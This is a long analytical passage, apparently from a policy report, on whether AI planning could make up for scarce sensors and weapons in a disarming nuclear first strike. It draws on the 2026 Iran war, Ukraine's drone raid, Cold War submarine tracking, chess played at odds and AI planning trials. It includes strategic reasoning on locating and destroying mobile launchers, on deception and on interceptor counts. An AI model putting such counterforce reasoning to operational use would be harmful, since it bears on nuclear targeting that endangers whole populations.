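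The November figures include rebuilding, but they also show how hard it is to confirm the results of an attack. The United States had satellites, drones and more than five weeks of control of the air, followed by months to study the evidence. An attacker who wanted to disarm a nuclear power would need to know within minutes, and with much more certainty, whether the attack had worked.

If the American and independent estimates are roughly right, two powerful air forces destroyed between a quarter and a half of Iran's launchers in 38 days. Israel alone is thought to have destroyed at least as large a share in twelve days the year before. Iran's better preparation is a plausible reason, although its force may also have been larger in 2026.

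Secretary of Defense Rock sees the survival of so many launchers as a repeat of 1944 and 1991, and thinks aircraft alone cannot reliably destroy mobile launchers. He acknowledges that so many may have survived because the attackers devoted relatively little of their effort to launchers. His conclusion is also too strong given the early losses. Even by the most pessimistic American estimate, Iran lost a quarter of its launchers, whereas Iraq in 1991 may have lost none to aircraft.

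### Why suppression is not enough

Iranian fire fell by about 90 per cent, a much steeper drop than any estimate of launcher losses. If half the launchers survived, they were firing at a fifth of their earlier rate, or about an eighth if three quarters survived. Even by Israel's lowest figures for surviving launchers, those launchers fired less than half as often as before.

Iran's launchers fired less for several reasons. Some were behind blocked entrances, and crews that might die within minutes of driving out had good reason to stay in. Iran had lost commanders who could coordinate large attacks, and by the last weeks of the war it was using more drones to save its missiles. Ankit Panda suggested in March that Iran might be firing less to preserve its launchers. If so, the fall in fire was partly Iran's choice, and Iran could have reversed it.

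Suppression was still very valuable to the attackers. *Race to the Bottom* estimates that the Emirates may have used 20 to 40 per cent of their interceptors in the first two days. At that rate they would have run out within about a week. After Iran's fire dropped, the Emirates could expect their interceptors to last through the war. Suppression kept Iran from launching some of its missiles in March, and in a conventional war that may be all that matters, even if the missiles survive.

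A nuclear arsenal can deter if it is able to deliver a small number of weapons eventually, even if it cannot fire every day. A launcher trapped behind a collapsed entrance for three weeks is therefore still useful if it can be dug out afterward. Its owner can wait until the attacker runs short of bombs or the drones leave. And a crew that would not risk its life to fire one more conventional missile might risk it to retaliate for a nuclear attack.

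Suppression also takes time to work, and it never stopped Iran's fire completely. On the quietest of the first five days, the Emirates still reported three missiles, which could have destroyed three cities if they had carried nuclear warheads and got past the defences.

### Operation Spider's Web

Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, Operation Spider's Web, is the strongest case of planning making up for a lack of weapons. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) describes 18 months of preparation. Ukrainian agents smuggled explosives and small drones into Russia, where they built wooden containers with roofs that opened by remote control. Trucks carried 117 drones in these containers to places near five air bases, and the drones took off from them at almost the same time.

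These were FPV drones like those used at the front, but pilots apparently controlled them over Russia's mobile phone network, possibly from inside Ukraine. If a drone lost its signal, it could follow a planned route on its own. Two of the bases were more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine, far beyond the drones' range, so trucks carried the drones within range.

Ukraine and outside analysts disagree about how many Russian aircraft Operation Spider Web destroyed. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* claimed that 41 aircraft were hit, most of them beyond repair. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025) reports that a NATO official also put the number hit at about 40 but thought that only 10 to 13 were completely destroyed. Janes compared videos with satellite images from before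 and after the raid and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, 2 damaged and 8 possibly damaged. According to The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*, satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed and drone footage suggested up to 23.

Most of the losses were bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. The 12 that Janes confirmed were seven Tu-95 bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one transport. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that President Zelensky put the damage at 34 per cent of Russia's bombers that carry cruise missiles. If he based this on 41 hits, the fleet had about 120 aircraft, and the 11 bombers that Janes confirmed were about 9 per cent of it. *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites experts who put the damage as high as 70 per cent of the bombers fit to fly. That figure is much higher partly because it excludes the many Russian bombers that were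 already out of service.

By Janes's count, Ukraine destroyed one aircraft for every ten drones it had brought. That is a very high rate for such cheap weapons, and it came mostly from Ukraine's decisions about which bases to attack, how to get close, and how to strike all of them before the Russians could react. The attack is a strong example of skill making up for missing equipment.

But the targets were unusually easy. The bombers stood in the open at bases that anyone could find on satellite photographs, so Ukraine didn't need to search for them, track them or break through concrete. A small charge in the right place can wreck an aircraft full of fuel. The same drones could not damage a missile silo or reach a submarine at sea. They could destroy a mobile launcher, but only if someone knew where it would be and brought them close to it.

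The raid also failed at one of the five bases, Ukrainka in the Russian Far East, because explosives went off on the way and no drones reached the airfield. Ukraine could accept this, because every bomber it destroyed was a gain. In a disarming strike, one such accident would have left a whole base able to retaliate. The method is also hard to repeat, since Russia can now search trucks and move or shelter its aircraft.

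### Tracking Soviet submarines

The closest the United States came to threatening another great power's hidden nuclear weapons was at sea. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union sent Yankee-class missile submarines to patrol the open ocean within range of America. The US Navy detected many of them as they left port, using radio interception and other intelligence. It also used SOSUS, a network of microphones on the sea floor, and later SURTASS, long lines of microphones that ships towed. American attack submarines then followed the Soviet boats, ready to sink them if war began.

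In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Long and Green describe this effort and conclude that American intelligence had much more success against submarines and mobile missiles than most scholars believe, and that second-strike forces have therefore been less safe than assumed. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but notes that they often rely on words such as "likely" and "could have" when describing what American intelligence could do. Many of the records are still secret, and no war tested whether the submarines could have sunk the boats they were following.

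Following a submarine for weeks without being detected takes a very skilled crew. But according to the book extract in *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), the American strategy also depended on the Soviet boats staying relatively noisy, their crews remaining unaware of how often the Americans followed them, and the boats continuing to patrol in open seas. Skill alone could not guarantee any of these conditions.

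The conditions did not last. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, had been selling secrets to the Soviet Union since the late 1960s. According to the Submarine Force Museum, he revealed details of American submarine operations and of SOSUS, and the Soviets reorganised their naval war plans partly because of what they learned. They also built longer-range missiles, so their submarines no longer had to approach America. The museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse, Part III* describes how the submarines could stay in Arctic waters near home, where Soviet aircraft, ships and other submarines protected them.

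When this happened, the skill of American crews became less valuable, although it had not declined. The navy responded in the 1980s with a strategy of sending forces into the seas around the Soviet Union and openly threatening the missile submarines there. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg 2005) traces this strategy to better intelligence about Soviet plans, but it also came with a major expansion of the fleet. Even then, some Soviet submarines could probably have fired their missiles.

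Equipment seems to have mattered more than skill overall. Long and Green write that the United States invested "massive resources" in finding submarines and mobile missiles. The microphones found the Soviet submarines, and quieter American submarines could follow them. Skill was mainly a complement to this equipment, as good crews and analysts got more out of it. Skill also depended on secrecy, because once the Soviets knew how the Americans tracked their submarines, they could change where the submarines went.

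### How a nuclear power would differ

In all of these campaigns except the Cold War tracking, the attacker could fail and try again. The United States and Israel had 38 days in 2026, and their control of the air let drones wait for a launcher to appear. Fighting against a nuclear power could be over in an hour. The United States and Israel also knew that Iran would fire back, and went to war anyway because they expected the damage to be tolerable.

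*Is the Hunt Back On?* explains why an American attack on China would be harder. The United States could not count on controlling the air, so it might be unable to keep aircraft or drones over areas where launchers hide. Its conventional cruise missiles lack the range to reach silos deep inside China, and it might already have used many of them by the time it decided to attack. In the war with Iran, a much weaker opponent, it used more than 1,000 Tomahawks and about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, nearly as many stealth missiles as remained in its stockpile. An attack with nuclear weapons would avoid some of these problems, but the United States would want to keep perhaps half of its deployed arsenal to deter Russia.

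Some differences would help the attacker. A state willing to use nuclear weapons would not have to seal tunnels for lack of suitable bombs, and it would have far more at stake than the coalition did in 1991. Using Wu's model, CSIS estimates that very few of China's mobile missiles would survive an attack in peacetime, when most are in their garrisons. If China had put its forces on high alert, an American strike in the 2030s might leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. That is a small fraction of the force, but more than Glaser and Fetter's lower threshold of ten.

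The defender would probably have some warning. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* notes that the United States spent about a month assembling ships and aircraft before it attacked Iran in 2026. It predicts that North Korea will add launchers, decoys and small bunkers, and will send its launchers into the field early if it sees a similar build-up. Dispersed and camouflaged launchers have historically been very hard to destroy, even for an attacker who controls the air. Nobody outside Iran knows how many of its launchers were in tunnels and how many were already in the countryside when the attacks began, so Iran's losses are weak evidence of how a fully dispersed force would have fared.

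## What AI decision-making has achieved with equal or inferior equipment

Chess comes closer to a test of decision-making alone than the campaigns against missile launchers, none of which kept equipment fixed while decisions improved. In chess, one player can start without a piece while everything else stays the same. Computers have been stronger than any human at ordinary chess for about two decades, so the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, built versions to play strong players in "odds" games, in which Leela starts without a knight, a rook or even its queen. Between two equally strong masters, an extra knight is normally enough to win.

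### Chess with a piece missing

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on home computers, has published many of the results. The results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and from Kaufman's posts in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The score counts a draw as half a win.

| Piece Leela lacked | Time for the human | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
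|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
| Knight | 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, a former US champion | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2,714 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Club players and masters, average rating 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
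| Queen | 1 minute | Players rated above 3,000 for one-minute games on the website Lichess, where ratings run high | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |

Leela does much worse when its human opponents have more time to think. Over a 60-move game, each human had 5 minutes in the fast rook games and 2 hours in the slow ones, while Leela moved quickly in both. Its results matched those of a player rated 2,909 in the fast games and 2,321 in the slow ones. A player with a 588-point lead would normally score about 97 per cent against the lower-rated player. Benjamin won his match with an hour to think, while Leela took about a second per move. Kaufman estimates that in slow games an extra rook gives a player rated about 2,400 an even match against Leela, and an extra knight does the same for a player rated about 2,600. The world's best players, rated above 2,700, should therefore still beat Leela with an extra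 knight if they have time to think.

In a public challenge with a $300 prize, the chess program Leela started each game without its queen, while its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, when most opponents had three minutes per game and no extra time per move. The organisers then added one second per move. Even so, Jeffery Xiong, whose rating for fast games is above 2,700, was the only master or grandmaster to win more games than he lost. He won 20 and lost 14.

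### Winning from behind

A player with fewer pieces should avoid even exchanges because, as Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, being outnumbered 9 to 8 is better than being outnumbered 5 to 4. The chess program Leela therefore keeps the position crowded and complicated until the human makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead beat it without playing at 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another chess program, and some people lost despite scoring over 90 per cent.

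This method depends on the opponent's mistakes. Ordinary chess programs assume that the opponent will find the best reply. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) had such a program play without its queen against a fixed opponent. It won 35 per cent of its games when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25 per cent when it examined 20,000, probably because a deeper search assigns no value to traps that a perfect player would avoid. Joshi's version searches deeply for its own moves but assumes that the opponent searches less deeply. It won 82 per cent of its games when it examined 20,000 positions per move.

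Such a program can also underestimate its opponent. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), Kaufman suggests that this is why Leela sometimes makes simple blunders when playing without its queen. Odds chess is good evidence for the idea, raised by Pruet and colleagues, that a deeper planner can set traps the other side cannot see. But the traps work because the program's designers have a good idea of the mistakes humans make.

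Skill can also achieve more in chess than in war. Both players see every piece, pieces always go where they are sent, and captures never fail. Each side moves one piece per turn, so a player with an extra queen can't act any faster, whereas in a battle under Lanchester's square law every extra unit adds to its side's fire. The handicaps are also fairly small. By the usual piece values, a full set is worth 39 points and a set without its queen 30. That ratio of 1.3 to 1 is far below the 3 to 1 that attackers traditionally want, although piece values are only a rough guide to fighting strength.

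### War games with hidden information

Programs now also beat the best humans at games in which each side hides information from the other. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and a piece reveals its rank only when it fights. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe a 20-game series between their program and Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The program won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program's play, and the program did not adapt to the way he played.

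In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces could move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that a program beat the top-ranked player by 16 games to 4.

Generals.io is closer to a military campaign. Two players expand their territory on a grid, build up armies and try to capture each other's base. They see only their own land and the squares next to it, plus a scoreboard of each side's total land and troops. Each player can make one move every half second, so a computer can't win by issuing more orders. Straka, Lisý and Schmid's (2026) program won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games, and beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 games to 18.

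Straka and colleagues also looked inside the program for signs that it was working out where the enemy base was. They divided the map into 64 blocks and studied the period after the two sides had met but before the program had seen the base. One part of the network focused on the correct block 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for random guessing. The researchers haven't shown that the program uses this signal to choose moves. If it does, the program can locate a hidden target fairly well from indirect evidence, without seeing more than a human player would.

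In all three games the sides started with equal forces, so the results show superior skill but not how large a disadvantage it could overcome. The best humans also won at least a fifth of their games in Fog of War chess and Generals.io. Sokota and colleagues explain that good Stratego play involves a lot of deliberate randomness, so top players lose more often than they would in chess.

### AI pilots

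In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged simulated dogfights in which a program built by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Both flew the same simulated aircraft, but the program received its opponent's exact position, which a real pilot has to judge by eye or with radar.

Tests with real aircraft followed. The U.S. Air Force reports that in 2023 AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in the first dogfights between an AI and a human pilot. The human flew an ordinary F-16, so the equipment was similar. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the programme made 21 test flights, that the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over, and that the Air Force did not disclose who won. According to SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight*, the Air Force said the AI did about as well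 as the human. Without scores, that is weak evidence for or against an AI advantage.

Later trials have moved towards the longer-range fighting that matters more in modern air war. In April 2026 the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to find and intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 such intercepts in eight flights. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that AI trained in simulation is flying Sweden's Gripen E fighter in trials of combat beyond visual range. These flights show that software can do part of a fighter pilot's job using the aircraft's own sensors. To show that it does the job better than a pilot, researchers would need to publish results from repeated fights between matched aircraft.

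### Machine-made battle plans

The US Air Force compared human and machine planning in 2025, in three experiments called DASH. The Air Force said that in the first, AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes. The second asked for ways to attack a given set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons, so humans and AI planned with the same equipment. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and AI tools produced ten in about 8 seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. The developers had had only two weeks to build the tools.

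Faster planning speeds up the whole attack by less than these figures, because the flight time stays the same. If planning takes 16 minutes and the aircraft then need 30 minutes to reach the target, planning 120 times as fast, in 8 seconds, cuts the total by only about a third, from 46 minutes to about 30.

The third experiment, in September 2025, also measured the quality of the plans. Six companies and one Air Force team brought AI tools to Las Vegas and worked with American, Canadian and British personnel. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a drifting navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official results. Humans took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best tool reached 97 per cent on the same measure, and the AI systems could produce plans in under a minute.

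In the experiment described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), humans and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's aims and tables of how well each missile and jammer worked. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the humans under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations but not the other kinds of warfare involved, and one had only two years' training. The humans often forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, but the best tools did not.

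The gap between 48 and 97 per cent therefore probably overstates the machines' advantage over an experienced staff working on familiar problems. It also compares the best of several tools with all the human participants, and the best human team may have done much better than 48 per cent. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could read them. People added weather effects by hand because the simulation could not fully include them.

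In this experiment, a plan succeeded if it looked workable. Nobody tested the plans against an enemy, and a workable plan can still be a poor one. Writing possible plans is only one of 13 steps that the Air Force lists between a problem and an order that units can execute. This is still the best public evidence that AI can improve military planning without new sensors or weapons, because both sides had the same forces and information.

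### Planning tools in the 2026 war with Iran

American forces used AI on a large scale in a real campaign in 2026. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools combined intelligence from different sources, helped rank targets and built strike packages (the aircraft and weapons assigned to an attack). The Americans struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

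Public accounts do not measure how much faster or better the planning became. The number of targets is a poor measure of this because it also depended on how many aircraft and bombs the United States had and on its control of the air. A staff without AI might have planned 340 strikes a day by using more people, or might have planned only half that number. There was no similar campaign without AI tools to compare this one with.

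Outsiders also cannot judge whether the tools chose better targets. Estimates of how many Iranian launchers survived differ so widely that nobody can say how well the attackers did, let alone how much the software contributed. Better target lists would have made little difference at many underground bases anyway, because the Americans were short of bombs that could destroy those bases. Measuring the tools' effect would require giving two similar staffs the same intelligence, but only one of them AI tools, and comparing how long each took to choose targets and how many of those targets were real.

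### Commanders' decisions and everyone else's

Most of these tools advise a headquarters, which supplies only part of what Biddle means by force employment. A commander decides where to attack, when to start and where to send the reserves. The rest of the modern system consists of decisions and habits spread among thousands of people. If a battalion attacks in 80 small groups, and each group makes 30 decisions about when to move, where to hide or whom to shoot at, headquarters will know about very few of those 2,400 decisions.

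The Battle of 73 Easting shows that good advice to commanders may achieve little on its own. A program that checked for missing reports might well have alerted the Iraqi commander when his outposts went silent. But in Biddle's simulations, warning alone hardly raised the losses of fully equipped American troops. For losses to rise much, the Iraqis also had to be properly dug in. Digging in and fighting from such positions takes trained crews, so in this battle good command decisions and skill throughout the force would each have made the other more effective.

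AI could also advise small groups of soldiers. In Ukraine, Russian commanders watching through drones already direct such groups by radio, and software could do the same for many groups at once. The soldiers would still have to shoot straight, stay hidden and keep moving under fire, and the enemy could jam the radio.

Uncrewed forces could get more of the modern system from AI, because the software makes the small decisions too. Training a good pilot takes years, and the Luftwaffe's experts could not make up for its novices. A program that flies as well as an expert can be copied into every aircraft. If this doubled the fleet's average lethality, the effect would be the same as having about 41 per cent more aircraft under Lanchester's square law, or twice as many under the linear law.

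Some of this may not need new aircraft. DARPA (2026) describes test flights of a standard F-16 converted so that AI can control it. Grossman and Goldman report that Ukraine has added software to cheap drones so that they stay locked on to a target in the camera image after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. The pilot hands over control before the drone enters the jammed area. The software then supplies the skill needed for the last part of the flight, so losing contact with headquarters matters less.

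Coordination between machines is at an earlier stage. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 two uncrewed FQ-44A Fury jets flew coordinated dogfighting manoeuvres under AI control for the first time. Biddle's methods require hundreds of units to support one another while under fire and with their communications jammed. Drones running identical software also make identical mistakes, so an enemy who finds a way to fool one may be able to fool them all. And a state that has to buy thousands of uncrewed vehicles before it can use the software gains new equipment as well as AI decision-making.

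### Cheaper prediction and the value of data

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. In their view, AI lowers the cost of prediction, which they define as using available information to fill in missing information. When an input becomes cheaper, its complements become more valuable, as cheaper cars make roads more valuable. The complements of prediction are data and judgment. By judgment, Goldfarb and Lindsay mean deciding what matters and how much.

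They use "judgment" in a narrower sense than it has in the rest of this discussion. If a program estimates a 70 per cent chance that a truck under a bridge is a missile launcher, that estimate is a prediction, even though it helps decide where to strike. Deciding whether to bomb the truck, given a 30 per cent chance of killing civilians for nothing, is judgment. So AI could greatly improve the choice of where to look and still leave people to decide which errors are acceptable.

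Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do best where data are plentiful and people agree on the goal, as in some logistics and maintenance. In combat, data are often scarce or misleading, goals conflict, and the enemy has a strong reason to corrupt the data. An army that relies on AI therefore gives its opponent new targets, and faster predictions may not help it win sooner.

The third DASH experiment fits this argument, since the best tool depended on data that people had prepared by hand. Grossman and Goldman also see a shortage of good data as a basic limit on military AI, and think that understanding the data matters more than having the newest model. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) instead emphasize control over what information and options reach commanders, which they think will do more to produce superior decisions than better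 sensors or faster weapons. But they offer no measurements, and they too warn that an enemy could steal or corrupt the data such a system depends on.

The game programs are the best counterexample, because they needed hardly any outside data. The Generals.io program learned entirely by playing against itself, in a simulator that can run over 40 million turns a second. But the simulator reproduced the real game exactly, and the rules defined what counted as winning. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Combat modellers don't have one, as the "base of sand" problem shows. A program trained in today's combat simulations would become very good at winning them, but might learn tactics that work only because the simulations are wrong.

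## Whether AI judgment could make up for scarce sensors and weapons

Good decisions come closest to replacing equipment when the attacker can choose when to strike. An attacker who struck without warning in peacetime would catch most Russian and Chinese mobile launchers in known garrisons, and would need no extra satellites.

### Surprise, patience and delay

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale describes such an attack. On an ordinary day most missile submarines are in port and the bombers are at their bases, so the only weapons whose locations are unknown are on a few submarines at sea. Missiles from the attacker's submarines near the coast could land in under ten minutes. Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to assess the attack and order a reply.

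Patience could also make up for weak sensors. Suppose ten launchers are in the field, and on any given day the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of locating each one. The chance of locating all ten on the same day is only 11 per cent, but an attacker who can wait a month has a 97 per cent chance of locating all ten on at least one day. Pimpale applies similar reasoning to the weather, since satellite cameras that can't see through cloud are still useful to someone who can wait for a clear day.

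This advantage disappears as the force grows. With 50 launchers in the field, the attacker would wait about 190 years on average for a day when all of them were in view. The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows how many launchers there are and that no crew has a hiding place that works every day.

A clever plan might also give the attacker more time. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks deterrence will probably survive AI, told 80,000 Hours that a cyberattack on command networks might delay a state's response while the attacker looked for the state's remaining weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that killing leaders could delay a response by a few minutes or hours. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, checking the results between salvos cut the number of missiles needed from 300 to about 111. If a deception gave the attacker an hour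 and a half to do this, it would save about 190 missiles.

The same essay considers persuading the victim not to retaliate. A state with superhuman AI might manipulate a rival's leaders, or demand concessions so small that none seemed worth a nuclear war. The attacker would then not have to find any launchers. But nobody knows in advance which demand would provoke nuclear retaliation, and the essay expects leaders to have AI advisers of their own that would expose the manipulation.

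Some past successes suggest that good judgment can make up for scarce weapons. Ukraine destroyed bombers far beyond its drones' flying range by using trucks to carry the drones closer, and chess programs have beaten grandmasters after giving up a rook. An AI planner might find similar weaknesses in a nuclear force, such as a week when nearly all the submarines are in port.

However, the losers in these cases had all made mistakes. Russia parked its bombers in the open, and the grandmasters were mostly playing fast games. An attacker who relies on planning alone needs the opponent to make mistakes, and for a disarming strike, those mistakes have to affect almost every weapon.

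### What a plan cannot supply

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon looks for limits that would hold for any AI, however capable. One limit is that no AI can predict a truly random choice. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI can't work out the choice before the order goes out. Rolling a die to pick a hiding place protects a launcher crew in the same way.

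RAND's study of AI and future warfare reaches a similar conclusion. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team holds that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have. The team therefore expects armies to keep letting local units decide how to carry out their orders, because those units know things that headquarters does not, and faster thinking at headquarters won't change that. In a disarming strike, the attacker would probably have no local units near the launchers.

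The RAND team also points to a limit on computation. An attacker tracking many launchers has to work out which sensor reports come from the same vehicle. If one satellite photographs ten similar trucks and another photographs ten trucks an hour later, there are 3.6 million ways to match the two sets. A third photograph raises the number to 13 trillion. Computers can still match two sets quickly, but no known method is always fast for three or more.

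Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks such problems rule out a complete first strike. According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist expects targets to keep escaping by exploiting ambiguity, movement and complicated surroundings. Winter-Levy hesitates to call the problem unsolvable, which seems right. Software can discard most of the 13 trillion matches because they are physically impossible. For example, a truck can't travel 200 kilometres in an hour on a mountain road. Approximate methods also work well already for assigning weapons to targets, another problem that is very hard in theory. But approximate answers contain errors, and losing track of a few launchers is enough to make a disarming strike fail.

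The limit set by scarce weapons is easier to calculate. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Even a perfect planner that could fire them one at a time and never wasted one on a missile already destroyed would stop only 24 missiles on average. Stopping 100 would take at least 182 interceptors of the same quality.

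### Careless and careful nuclear forces

In Biddle's simulations of 73 Easting, the Americans' advantages helped far more against a careless defender than against a careful one. The same probably applies to nuclear forces. A force that stays in garrison, trains at the same few sites and reports by radio at regular hours is exposed, as the Iraqi tanks were, and a good planner might destroy nearly all of it using the attacker's existing sensors. If the force keeps some launchers moving, chooses their hiding places at random and limits radio use, the same planner can achieve much less.

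A nuclear force can also benefit when only some of its crews are careful, whereas the Iraqis in the simulations gained almost nothing by correcting only one of their two mistakes. Suppose an attacker destroys 99 per cent of the launchers with careless crews and half of those with careful ones. If all 100 crews are careless, one launcher survives on average. If ten are careful, about six survive. Six surviving launchers might deter an attack, but an army in which only a tenth of the tank crews fought well would probably still lose the battle.

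Careful crews don't help much if the whole force shares a weakness, as Soviet missile submarines did when they were noisy enough for the US Navy to follow. An AI planner would be most dangerous if it found such a weakness, for example a maintenance schedule that revealed which launchers were about to move. The arsenal's owner could also use AI to look for these weaknesses, and would have much better access to its own schedules than any spy.

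Pimpale's surprise attack depends most on China and Russia keeping launchers in garrison, which is also the easiest habit for them to change. If either country became worried, it could send more launchers out within days, at some extra risk. Even if neither did, submarines already at sea would be a problem for the attacker. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could ruin an otherwise perfect attack.

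### AI on the defender's side

Christian Brose, head of strategy at the arms company Anduril, has predicted that hiding will become much harder, if not impossible, as sensors spread across the world. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) quotes him but points out that armed forces are also developing AI to deceive those sensors.

The RAND team calls such systems "fog of war machines". According to ScienceBlog, they would direct large numbers of decoys, time movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generate false radio traffic, and sometimes reveal real units to add to the confusion. The team notes that famous past deceptions often depended on talented amateurs. AI could plan deception continuously, just as it plans supply or air traffic.

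Some of these tricks would target the attacker's software directly. Programs that detect fakes have to be trained on genuine examples. An article in War on the Rocks suggested that a state could add the telltale flaws of faked messages to its real ones, so that the enemy's software could not be trained to tell them apart. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes underwater drones that could imitate a missile submarine and change their signature as needed.

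If both sides have equally good AI, the defender should gain more from it, because the attacker has to see through almost every deception while the defender needs only a few to work. The defender may not even need AI. Pimpale explains how a contest over mobile launchers might develop:

- The defender covers roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves.
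- The attacker turns to satellite cameras, which can see through the mesh by day in clear weather.
- The defender lays opaque cloth over the mesh.
- The attacker builds satellites with lasers sensitive enough to detect a truck's exhaust as it leaks out.
- The defender seals and ventilates the tunnels, or runs the trucks on electricity.

Pimpale thinks the defender could put up the mesh and cloth within months. The exhaust-detecting satellites would need new research and then a launch programme. A better plan can't make a camera see through cloth, so if the attacker has only the sensors it started with, the cloth may be enough for the defender to win the contest.

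Hiding launchers has drawbacks that a clever attacker could exploit. Mesh blocks phone and satellite navigation signals, so Pimpale expects a state to build a few hundred miles of tunnel on closed government land instead of covering public roads. The attacker would then know roughly where to aim. If the tunnels were 500 kilometres long and one warhead could wreck 5 kilometres, 100 warheads would destroy every launcher inside without the attacker having to find them. The attacker would be making up for poor sensors with more weapons, and good judgment would only help it recognise that destroying the launchers was worth using that many warheads. The defender could respond by keeping some launchers elsewhere.

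Other defences are more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that frightened governments might allow more people to order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch. Either would make a disarming strike harder but an accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AI will defeat nuclear deterrence, but they note that the weapons are simple and unnetworked, so an attacker would have little to hack directly.

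### Replacing equipment or producing more of it

Most arguments that AI will end nuclear deterrence depend on AI producing equipment. Pimpale's is the most detailed. Even his surprise attack needs missile defences to stop the weapons it misses, and he says these defences would make the whole plan workable. He proposes thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space, along with radar satellites and underwater drones. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI could build all this in two to five years.

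Pimpale's evidence that AI could cut costs by a factor of ten comes partly from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only by a factor of about two to three. To reach ten, the cost of making the products and running launches would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks much of this could happen because the price of parts also covers similar work by suppliers. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. His argument is plausible for specialised electronics, but less so for fuel, metal and launch operations.

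The number of interceptors may also be too low. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because most of them would be over other parts of the world when the missile launched. At that rate, 100,000 would stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles accelerated faster. The estimate may not apply to the improved interceptors Pimpale envisions, but it shows why the scheme depends so heavily on cheap mass production.

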